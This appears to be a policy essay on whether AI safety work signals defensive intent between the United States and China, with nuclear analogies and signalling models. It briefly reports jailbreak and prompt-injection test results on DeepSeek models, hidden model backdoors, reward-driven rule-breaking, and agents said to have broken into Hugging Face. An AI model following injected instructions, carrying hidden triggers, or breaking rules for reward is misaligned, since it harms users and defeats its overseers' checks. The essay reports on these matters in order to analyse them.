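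The largest program of this kind began when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four new countries. Under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid for safer railcars and storage containers, armored blankets to protect warheads in transit, and better security at nuclear sites. By the end of 1996 the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all gone to Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists also began working together directly in 1992, starting with visits to each other's laboratories.

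Russian officials were wary of letting Americans into secret sites, and Congress worried about the cost. Frketic and colleagues note that supporters promoted the program to Congress as a way to dismantle an enemy's weapons, and expected money for safety alone to be harder to get. Most of the cooperation survived until 2014, when relations broke down over Ukraine.

### Why some transfers worked

| Case | What both sides feared | Military gain for the recipient | Weapon design information needed | Result |
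|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | War by accident | Easier dispersal, but it could already strike the United States | None, because a general description was enough | Shared |
| Russia, after 1991 | Theft or loss of weapons | Little, because many of the weapons were leaving service | Little, because most of the work was on transport and storage | Shared widely |
| China, 1990s | Unauthorized use, though its warheads were mostly in storage | Easier move to higher readiness | More, because modern locks are part of the weapon | Locks refused |
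| Pakistan, after 2001 | Theft by extremists | Easier deployment against India | More, and perhaps from both countries | Locks refused, guarding equipment supplied |

Fear of an accident was necessary but not enough, since Washington worried more about Pakistan's weapons than it ever had about China's and still withheld the locks. The need for design information better distinguishes the cases where Washington shared locks from those where it didn't. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes the Soviet transfer to a benefit both sides recognized and to the simplicity of early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing weapons secrets.

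Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a fuller version of this argument in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). When a device is simple, the other side may only need to learn that it exists and roughly what it does. Its engineers can then build their own, and neither country has to show the other the inside of a warhead. Engineers pass on the know-how for more complex safety systems by working together, so sharing those systems requires trust between the two countries' experts as well as willing governments. Russian and American scientists had time to build that trust in the 1990s, while the Chinese exchange ended within a few years. The table can't prove that trust made the difference, because relations with China were also worse for other reasons.

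RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, and applies the lesson to AI. Contact between American and Chinese experts on nuclear security is now mostly unofficial. Ten years ago the two governments jointly opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing, but rivalry has since derailed their official work there, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026 NTI met Chinese experts at the center for two days of talks, in a series that began in 2018. Such talks can keep the experts in contact, but sharing a safety device would require a decision by their governments.

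## AI safety work as rival governments see it

AI safety work covers research, testing, rules and institutions meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Governments and companies that pay for this work tend to think it shows they are responsible, but a rival may see a country making its most powerful tool more dependable. Much of the work has the same limit as nuclear locks, which stop officers from using weapons without authorization but do not restrain the government that authorizes their use.

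What a rival can infer from a state's AI safety work depends on whether the work lowers the danger to the rival, whether an expansionist state would do it too, and whether the rival can check it.

### How little most safety work reveals

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or expansionist, then learns that the rival funds research on keeping AI under control. If 90 percent of security-seeking states and 80 percent of expansionist ones would fund such research, the chance that the rival is security-seeking rises from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. If the rival instead lets foreign inspectors into its data centers, which 60 percent of security-seeking states and 10 percent of expansionist ones would do, the chance rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

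| What the government learns | Security-seeking states that would do it | Expansionist states that would do it | Chance the rival is security-seeking if it does | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival funds control research | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| The rival admits inspectors | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

About 15 independent pieces of evidence like the first would move the estimate as far as the second does alone. In the last column, a state that funds control research gains three points, but a state that doesn't loses 17, so governments have good reason to do such work but should expect little credit for it.

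The most debatable assumption is that 80 percent of expansionist states would fund control research. An expansionist in a hurry might skimp on it, and if only half funded it, seeing the research would raise the estimated chance that a state is peaceful to 64 percent. But a state that plans to use AI against others has more reason than most to want AI that obeys, especially if it plans to rely on AI heavily. The assumption that 60 percent of peaceful states would accept inspectors is also debatable, because many would refuse them for fear of spies.

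### Six kinds of safety work

| Kind of work | Does it lower the danger to the rival? | Would an expansionist state do it? | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping AI under its owner's control | Escape becomes less likely, but deliberate use becomes more effective | Yes | It can read published methods, but can't see whether the owner uses them |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes, if the owner holds back models that fail | Yes, and it would learn which models make good weapons | Only where the tests are public |
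| Protection of model weights | Terrorists are less likely to get the model, but the owner keeps its lead | Yes | Hardly, because showing the defenses weakens them |
| AI for cyber defense | Yes, for software that both countries use | Yes, but it would keep some of the flaws it found | It can see repairs, but not the flaws the owner keeps |
| Binding rules and pauses | Yes, if they slow the most dangerous work | Less often, if they really cost it speed | The text is public, but compliance needs inspection |
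| Tests of the rival's own models | Only if the rival can use the results to fix flaws | Yes | Partly, if the models and tests are public |

Control research is the hardest for rivals to interpret because the same methods benefit both the owner and everyone else. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as people want, but it also made them much more useful.

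Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use also work for an attacker. A government can use the scores to decide which of its models to keep away from criminals and which to give to its own hackers.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Guarding them helps the rival too, by keeping the model from terrorists and making it harder for the model to escape. But it also stops the rival from stealing the model, so the rival sees a leader that improves its safeguards as protecting its lead. Chinese companies mostly publish their weights, which avoids this suspicion but raises another. A joint report released by the House Homeland Security Committee in November 2026 called open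 publication a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Americans who hold this view would probably also be alarmed if Chinese companies decided to keep their weights secret.

Cyber defense already had a security dilemma before AI became good at it. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan pointed out that a state defends its networks best if it knows what its rivals are preparing, and the surest way to find out is to break into their networks. A government that finds an intruder in its systems can't tell whether the intruder came to learn about threats or to prepare an attack, because the same access serves both purposes. AI that finds flaws in software makes this worse, since attackers can use a flaw until somebody repairs it. A state that reports flaws to the software's makers gives up the chance to use them in attacks, and its rival's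 computers get the repair too. Reporting flaws is therefore a much better signal of defensive intent than control research, although a state could report most of the flaws it finds and keep the most useful ones secret.

Rules and pauses can be evidence of a country's intentions because they may put that country at a disadvantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Donald Trump has treated safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and in Paris in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disagrees, arguing that leads disappear within months anyway, that clear rules often help companies, and that a race without rules gives every country's enemies better tools.

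If safety rules barely slow a country's AI development, a safety law is good policy but a weak signal of defensive intent, since even an expansionist state would do well to adopt one. But a signal's strength depends on what the sender believes it is giving up. As long as Washington believes that safety rules slow it down, a binding American law should reassure Beijing, provided Beijing knows that Washington believes this.

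A conditional offer to pause is weaker evidence of defensive intent than a unilateral pause. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause together under effective verification. It reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. That is probably true, but a laboratory that makes such an offer gives up nothing until the others accept. Ronald Reagan's offer to share his missile shield had the same weakness. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai who analyzed the proposal also discuss Anthropic's "AI safety narrative" as part of the company's long-term positioning, so they did not read the proposal as a plain expression of fear.

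### How Washington tests Chinese models

In 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its work includes voluntary testing with American companies, but under Trump's AI Action Plan it is also supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models and assess "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems". The same office is therefore responsible for both finding safety problems and helping the United States stay ahead.

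CAISI published its first big evaluation of a Chinese developer on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and DeepSeek's models were behind on almost all of them. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions that attackers had slipped into their tasks.

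A safety institute should publish results like those last two, and DeepSeek could have used them to improve its models. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates", so a Chinese official reading his statement would have seen the study as an advertisement for American AI.

CAISI also counted censorship among DeepSeek's security shortcomings, and found that its models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer can't fix this shortcoming without breaking the law, but CAISI has to consider it when advising American users. Safety testing can't resolve this difference because the two governments disagree about what counts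 as harm.

CAISI's later reports did more to earn a skeptic's trust. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. The estimates differ largely because the two organizations used different tests.

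| Test | Can outsiders see the questions? | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No, apart from a few partners | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |

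CAISI prefers to include hidden questions because a model may have seen public ones in training. Hidden questions probably do give a fairer picture, but DeepSeek can't rerun them. A Chinese official who suspects the Americans of choosing tests that favor their own models has only CAISI's word that it chose the tests before seeing any results.

There are some reasons to trust CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4. CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on one public benchmark to make sure it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more. An office that only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would have left out V4's lower cost.

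Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the next assessment. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a week later the two bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten tries, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Another test asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control about 20 times. Kimi K3 never did, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

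A Chinese reader could conclude from this that Moonshot's safeguards need work, and also that Washington has measured, to half a step, how much better its own models are at breaking into networks. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. This is good practice in a safety test, but a military would also want to use the models with their safeguards off.

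The House Homeland Security Committee's report makes it still harder for a Chinese developer to reassure anyone. It finds that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This may well be true, since a hidden flaw could wait for a trigger that no tester thinks of. But if 99 percent of sound models and 95 percent of sabotaged ones would pass a test, passing it would raise a 50 percent chance that a model is sound to only 51 percent. The report also has a classified annex, so nobody in China can see all the evidence.

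Testing can also be the first step toward a ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes both banning Chinese models outright and ignoring their risks, but as its title suggests, testing can lead to restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. It also wants allies to act together against the spread of Chinese models.

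### Safety bodies and rules in China

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research institutes. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the presentation, wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the association's members were doing advanced work on testing models. A few months before the summit, 17 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry. Western companies had signed similar commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

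A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A second version, published a year later, added preventing loss of control to its principles. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests that put Chinese and American models through the same tasks, so each country now tests the other's models, at least among researchers. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

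These steps face the same doubts in Washington that CAISI's tests face in Beijing. The commitments are voluntary and the frameworks are mostly guidance, so outsiders can read them but can't see whether companies comply. Americans can test the models, however, and CAISI found their safeguards weak. Americans can take this to mean that Beijing's safety talk is insincere, but it could also mean that Chinese companies are short of computing power and use what they have to improve performance.

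Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. When a Chinese intelligence chief talks about AI *anquan*, he may mean AI systems escaping human control, foreign spying or threats to the Party's rule, and American readers can choose whichever meaning fits their existing beliefs. American officials have also made their own terms less clear by removing "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

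### The suspicion that safety is a brake

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and said the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

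The Chinese version of that editorial, published in Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), said that Amodei's plan only looked like a campaign against *neijuan*, the Chinese term for pointless, exhausting competition. Anyone who thinks the United States wants to hold China down will find plenty of support in Amodei's essay. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report by the nationalist Shanghai news site Guancha, Amodei wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He also wanted strict verification, because China would gain the advantage if the United States held back and China did not.

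A frightened security seeker would demand verification. The condition that a slowdown preserve the leader's advantage is harder to defend as a safety measure, because the leader gives up little and an expansionist would accept it too. Anthropic has also written that successful engagement with China on safety is most likely if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. To Beijing, this sounds like an offer to discuss safety once China has lost.

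Triolo's history explains why Chinese officials had heard this before. The idea of controlling computing power began among people worried about AI no matter who built it. Around 2021 and 2022, he writes, the focus shifted to China, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips there. Triolo dislikes the controls and may overstate their connection to the original idea, since Washington also had military reasons. But somebody in Beijing who saw a safety idea lead to export controls has learned to ask what the next one will lead to. If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

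The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a study that attributes the plan's failure to Soviet fear that it would cement American dominance. The lesson for AI is that a rival won't think a proposal is fair if it locks in one country's lead.

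Chinese commentators apply the same suspicion to other American warnings. In September the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of the American think tank's report on Chinese models. The journal's editors wrote in the introduction that all these "security threats" ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. But they told readers to read the report critically to learn how Americans think.

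The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has followed the same course. In early September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. The Chinese Commerce Ministry answered that the United States was using a crackdown on distillation as a "pretext" for monopoly, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. It added that American companies also distill Chinese models. In July, after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies did this while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, as translators at Georgetown University noted in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.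 These two claims are hard to reconcile, so Washington had little reason to be persuaded.

The American government did not want the slowdown, which seriously weakens the theory that AI safety is an American plot. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump rejected it and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that companies that thought their models were dangerous were free to slow down on their own. Guancha reported both remarks, so its readers could see that Washington was divided. A sensible reading is that Amodei fears both China and losing control of AI, and that his proposal addresses both fears.

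### When safety research speeds up the race

Safety work can also unintentionally make a rival less safe. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the first-mover advantages of patent races. In the model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

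One government's progress on AI safety can lead a rival to take more risk. Suppose a new AI system has a 40 percent chance of causing a serious accident if its owner deploys it immediately, and every six months of further work halves that chance. Two governments will each accept a 10 percent risk, so both plan to wait a year. Then one of them finds a control method that halves the risk at every stage, so it reaches 10 percent after six months and deploys. The other doesn't have the method but is afraid of being second, so it also deploys after six months, at a 20 percent risk.

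| Case | Wait before deploying | Risk for each government's system | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the method | 12 months | 10% and 10% | 19% |
| One has it and the other rushes to keep up | 6 months | 10% and 20% | 28% |
| Both have it and both deploy sooner | 6 months | 10% and 10% | 19% |
| Both have it and both still wait | 12 months | 5% and 5% | 10% |

The discovery raised the total risk, although the government that made it took no more risk than before. Sharing the method returns the total risk to its original level. The risk falls below that level only if the two governments also agree not to use the gain to move faster. The increase depends on the other government's fear of being second. If that government had kept waiting, the total risk would have stayed at 19 percent.

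A rival government has reason to dislike safety research even when it believes the researchers mean well, because a breakthrough in control suggests that the other side may soon deploy an AI system.

### What rivals could share

If sharing safety work helps, rivals need to know which kinds they can share without hurting themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses whether cooperation in each of four areas would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

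| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Mostly not | Little, if limited to facts both already know | Chip designs and data center security | Hidden flaws that let a cheater pass |
| Shared protocols and standards | No | Little | Little, away from military subjects | Standards that favor one side's companies |
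| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computers | Some, because general tools speed up all research | Some, though joint use makes it easier to notice | Details of national computing systems | Sabotage or misuse |
| Methods of evaluation | Indirectly, if developers chase the scores | Yes, by teaching it how to get more out of a model | Knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks | Tampering during joint tests |

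Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas easier than the others. They also suggest ways to reduce the risks of verification. Engineers could develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Inspectors could use only instruments that both sides have approved, like the fixed-resolution cameras that countries used for observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. They also propose common standards for guarding model weights, so that a third party could confirm that a company's protection is adequate without accessing them.

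Their ranking measures the danger of cooperating, not how much cooperation would reassure anyone. Shared standards are low in risk because they mostly record what everyone knows. An expansionist state could sign them too, so they would do little for trust. Verification tools are a better choice on both counts, but only if governments use them. A state can spend years developing ways to inspect data centers without ever letting an inspector into one. Until it lets one in, rivals learn about as much about its intentions from this research as they do from control research.

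The tools are also immature. Mathematical methods for proving that software does what it should are still inadequate for language models and complex agents, according to the paper. Checking how much computing power a country has used may be easier because it involves buildings and chips, but the monitoring hardware would have to resist tampering by the country that owns it.

American and Chinese scientists cooperate far more than their governments do. They write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Any trust that joint work builds among scientists is also hard for either government to see.

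### Whether a shared fear reassures

Some people think safety work does reassure rivals, because it shows that a government fears a danger both sides face. A government that worries about its own AI escaping has a reason to go slowly, whatever it thinks of its rival, and that makes it less threatening. There is some evidence that the United States and China recognize a common danger. Both took part in the first international scientific report on AI safety, along with 28 other countries. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even Guancha, in the article that mocked Amodei, quoted a Reuters columnist's warning that AI might already be getting out of control.

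Fear of losing control of AI can change a state's behavior. In Kydd's model, an expansionist gets 3 from exploiting a rival's restraint and 2 from mutual restraint. If racing ahead also carried a 15 percent chance of a loss of control that lowered the racer's payoff by 10, racing would be worth 3 − 1.5, or 1.5, and even an expansionist would prefer restraint. A rival that could be sure the expansionist believed in this risk would have good reason to relax.

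Warnings about AI can make defensive intent harder to recognize because they reveal power as well as fear. When the head of a leading American laboratory says that AI agents may soon be able to take over the internet, a Chinese planner learns that Americans are frightened and that they may be close to having such agents. Triolo worries that a government could attack data centers or move against Taiwan if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. American fear would do little to reassure a planner who thought the United States was that close.

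Second, control research reveals that a state fears losing control, but successful research reduces that fear. If the chance of losing control falls from 15 percent to 5 percent, racing ahead is worth 3 − 0.5, or 2.5, to the expansionist state, and it races. A rival that doubts the other side's intentions is reassured while the other side has a serious control problem and knows it, and successful safety research ends that reassurance.

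## Proposals to show that powerful AI will not be used against rivals

A government that learned to control very powerful AI could deliberately use it against its rivals, which would give them another reason for fear. In February 2026, Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examined how the United States could convince other countries that it would not do this. They focused on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They define "trampling" as using such a lead to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample anyone even if it would be easy.

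They argue that restraint would serve the United States itself. A nuclear-armed rival that expected the United States to trample it might attack while it still could, despite some risk of nuclear war. It might do so even if only private companies had powerful AI, because outsiders may see little difference between a company and its government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

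### How much reassurance a rival needs

In Patell and Guest's formal model, the United States first sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose a preventive war would leave the rival 10 units worse off and trampling would leave it 100 units worse off. The rival does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance of trampling is below 10/100, or 10 percent.

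The chance that the United States tramples a rival depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would then trample the rival. If the rival puts these at 30, 50 and 50 percent, the overall chance is 7.5 percent, and the rival does not attack, even without reassurance. If progress in AI raises the rival's estimate that a decisive advantage is possible to 80 percent, the overall chance becomes 20 percent. To avoid an attack, the United States would then have to lower the rival's estimate that it would use the advantage to trample them from 50 to 25 percent. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than it first appears because the United States would not have to lower that estimate to zero.

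The United States may find it difficult to show that it won't use powerful AI against rivals, for two reasons. The first is the "power shift problem." The United States now needs allies and trading partners, and its rivals can hurt it, so its current conduct is weak evidence of what it would do without those limits. The second is that penalties would deter it less. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, losing $1 trillion would hurt about as much as losing $100 billion does now.

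The other, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. Elections bring in new people, and leaders who never wanted to dominate anyone may start to want it once they can. In the example above, suppose a restrained government has a 3 percent chance of turning aggressive each year. After four years the chance is about 11 percent, so the rival attacks even if it was certain at the start that the American government was restrained. A Soviet hard-liner would have needed months to reverse Gorbachev's arms cuts, but a government that already had a decisive advantage might need very little time to use it.

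### Costs that fall due only on misuse

Patell and Guest apply Kai Quek's four kinds of costly signal to this problem. The table shows how each kind, at a cost of 120, would affect an aggressive government that would gain 100 by trampling a rival.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Result if it tramples | Result if it does not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | −20 | −120 | Tramples |
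| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | −20 | −120 | Tramples |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it tramples | −20 | 0 | Keeps its word |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it does not trample | −20 | 0 | Keeps its word |

A sunk cost is gone whatever the government does next, so it gives an aggressive government no reason for restraint. It could still reassure rivals if only a peaceful government would accept it, but an aggressive government would accept a larger one. Suppose a preventive attack would leave the United States worse off by 10. A peaceful government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 110, because avoiding the attack also lets it gain 100 later. It will therefore match any sunk cost that a peaceful government would accept, and then wait. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a first step could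 separate the two types because an expansionist expected to lose more by taking it. Here the expansionist has more to gain from looking peaceful. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason.

Tying hands means making a promise that carries a large penalty if broken. In the example the penalty has to be at least 100, because a penalty of 60 would still leave an aggressive government 40 better off breaking the promise. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of government will make the promise, so the rival doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to because neither kind would break the promise.

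The usual penalty for a broken promise is a damaged reputation, which is probably far too small to hold a state to a promise not to use powerful AI against its rivals. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other countries normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not care.

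Reducible costs avoid this weakness because the penalty is a deposit that the state has already paid. In Quek's example, a state shows its willingness to fight by building bomb shelters, and it recovers part of the expense if war comes. Patell and Guest reverse this, so the state recovers its money by not fighting. The deposit would still have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and in their model a state that pays it and is attacked anyway loses the deposit too.

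### Five ways to make the promise

Patell and Guest turn these ideas into a list of policies. They doubt that any one policy would be enough but hope that several together might be.

The simplest proposal is to change the documents in which AI developers describe how a model should behave. Developers train their models to follow these documents, and the United States could have them add respect for other countries' sovereignty, which it has already promised in the UN Charter. If every American model reliably refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, this would be a foreclosure guarantee, a measure that makes a threat nearly impossible to carry out. But no one knows how to make models that reliable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and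 cite the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. Adding the principle would still be some evidence of American aims, even though the government could remove it, but perhaps no more than the UN Charter already provides.

Engineers could also build limits into the chips that run AI, so that a model never gains the most threatening abilities. This technology may take several more years to develop. Even with such limits, a model that is good at ordinary research can help invent a weapon without having any obviously dangerous skill. Preventing this would mean keeping AI out of much useful science.

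Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order in secret. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders, or report it afterwards "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline. They also want Congress to have more say over first strikes, though bills to strengthen its war powers failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The 2014 bill covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons could fall outside that definition, because it could be over in an hour without any soldiers taking part.

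New rules for AI-derived weapons might also backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire such weapons. Congressional oversight would reassure Chinese officials only if they believed Congress would resist an attack on China, but members of both parties compete to be tough on Beijing. Oversight would help most against a president acting alone, which is a real danger but only part of what Beijing fears.

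The escrow proposal is an example of a reducible cost. The United States would give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it trampled on others. If it got them back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep using remotely while they stayed in a country it does not control. That country could seize or destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack.

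This is the most concrete of the proposals, but the deposit of chips would have to grow as the country's total grows. If the United States put a tenth of its chips abroad and its total then doubled every year, those chips would be little more than 1 percent of the total after three years. An aggressive government might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike both its rival and the host at the same moment.

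The last proposal, active shields, is for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that the weapons worked this way, that the United States could not remove the restriction, and that it had few other weapons. The sensors would have to resist deception by both sides, because the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have a reason to argue for a trigger it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think a simpler rule could work better, such as making a missile shut down if it enters a certain country's airspace, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

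The dispute over missile defense suggests another problem. A shield that reacted only to attacks could still stop a rival's retaliation, as an interceptor can, so it would frighten rivals unless the United States had also given up the weapons it would need to strike first.

Patell and Guest consider the deposits and the self-restricting weapons speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today, and they are not sure that it should. A rival that saw Washington making promises about its AI might demand more promises, including some unrelated to survival.

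### Checking the promise

A rival could observe some of these measures directly, for example by counting the chips in a foreign data center or reading a new law. But to trust a limit on American AI itself, it would have to know that the powerful models it had heard of could not or would not help overpower it, and that there were no other powerful American models.

Checking a known model is difficult because its owner wants to keep it secret. An inspector who learned enough to be sure what it could do might also learn how to build one. The owner could also retrain the model after the inspector left, which would quickly make the result out of date. AI systems also help to design their successors, so a harmless model could help build a dangerous one. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each model must pass its restrictions on to the next. They warn that developers could then no longer correct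 the AI's goals, which is a well-known safety risk.

Ruling out secret models may be more practical, because training a powerful one takes many chips. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Miles Brundage proposes an accounting system in which a country shows how it used most of its computing power. Inspectors would try to shrink the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. A country that accounted for 95 percent of two million advanced chips would still have 100,000 unexplained, enough for a very serious secret project. The accounting would have to be much more complete than that, and keep improving as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

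### Is a decisive advantage possible?

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, thinks that AI is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. A country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack or by intercepting nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has to find and destroy 200 submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and each attempt is independent. If each attempt has a 99 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent, that chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one in five chance of losing cities. The defender can also add decoys. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could estimate its chance of success.

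He thinks a perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a frightened state could smuggle bombs into the shielded country, as traffickers do with drugs. He points out that the United States has a far larger economy and arsenal than North Korea but still can't safely invade it.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be "like gorillas pondering how they might be defeated by human beings". Fearon answers this kind of argument by saying that if AI may have any ability the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it and there is nothing useful to discuss. That is a good reason for planners to concentrate on the cases they can analyze, but it is not evidence that the other cases won't happen.

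If Fearon is right, an aggressive government would gain much less by attacking a nuclear power, so a modest penalty might be enough to deter it. Rivals would therefore find promises of restraint easiest to believe when their nuclear weapons already protect them and they need the promises least. The United States could also strengthen his argument by not weakening its rivals' ability to retaliate, but it is doing the opposite with Golden Dome.

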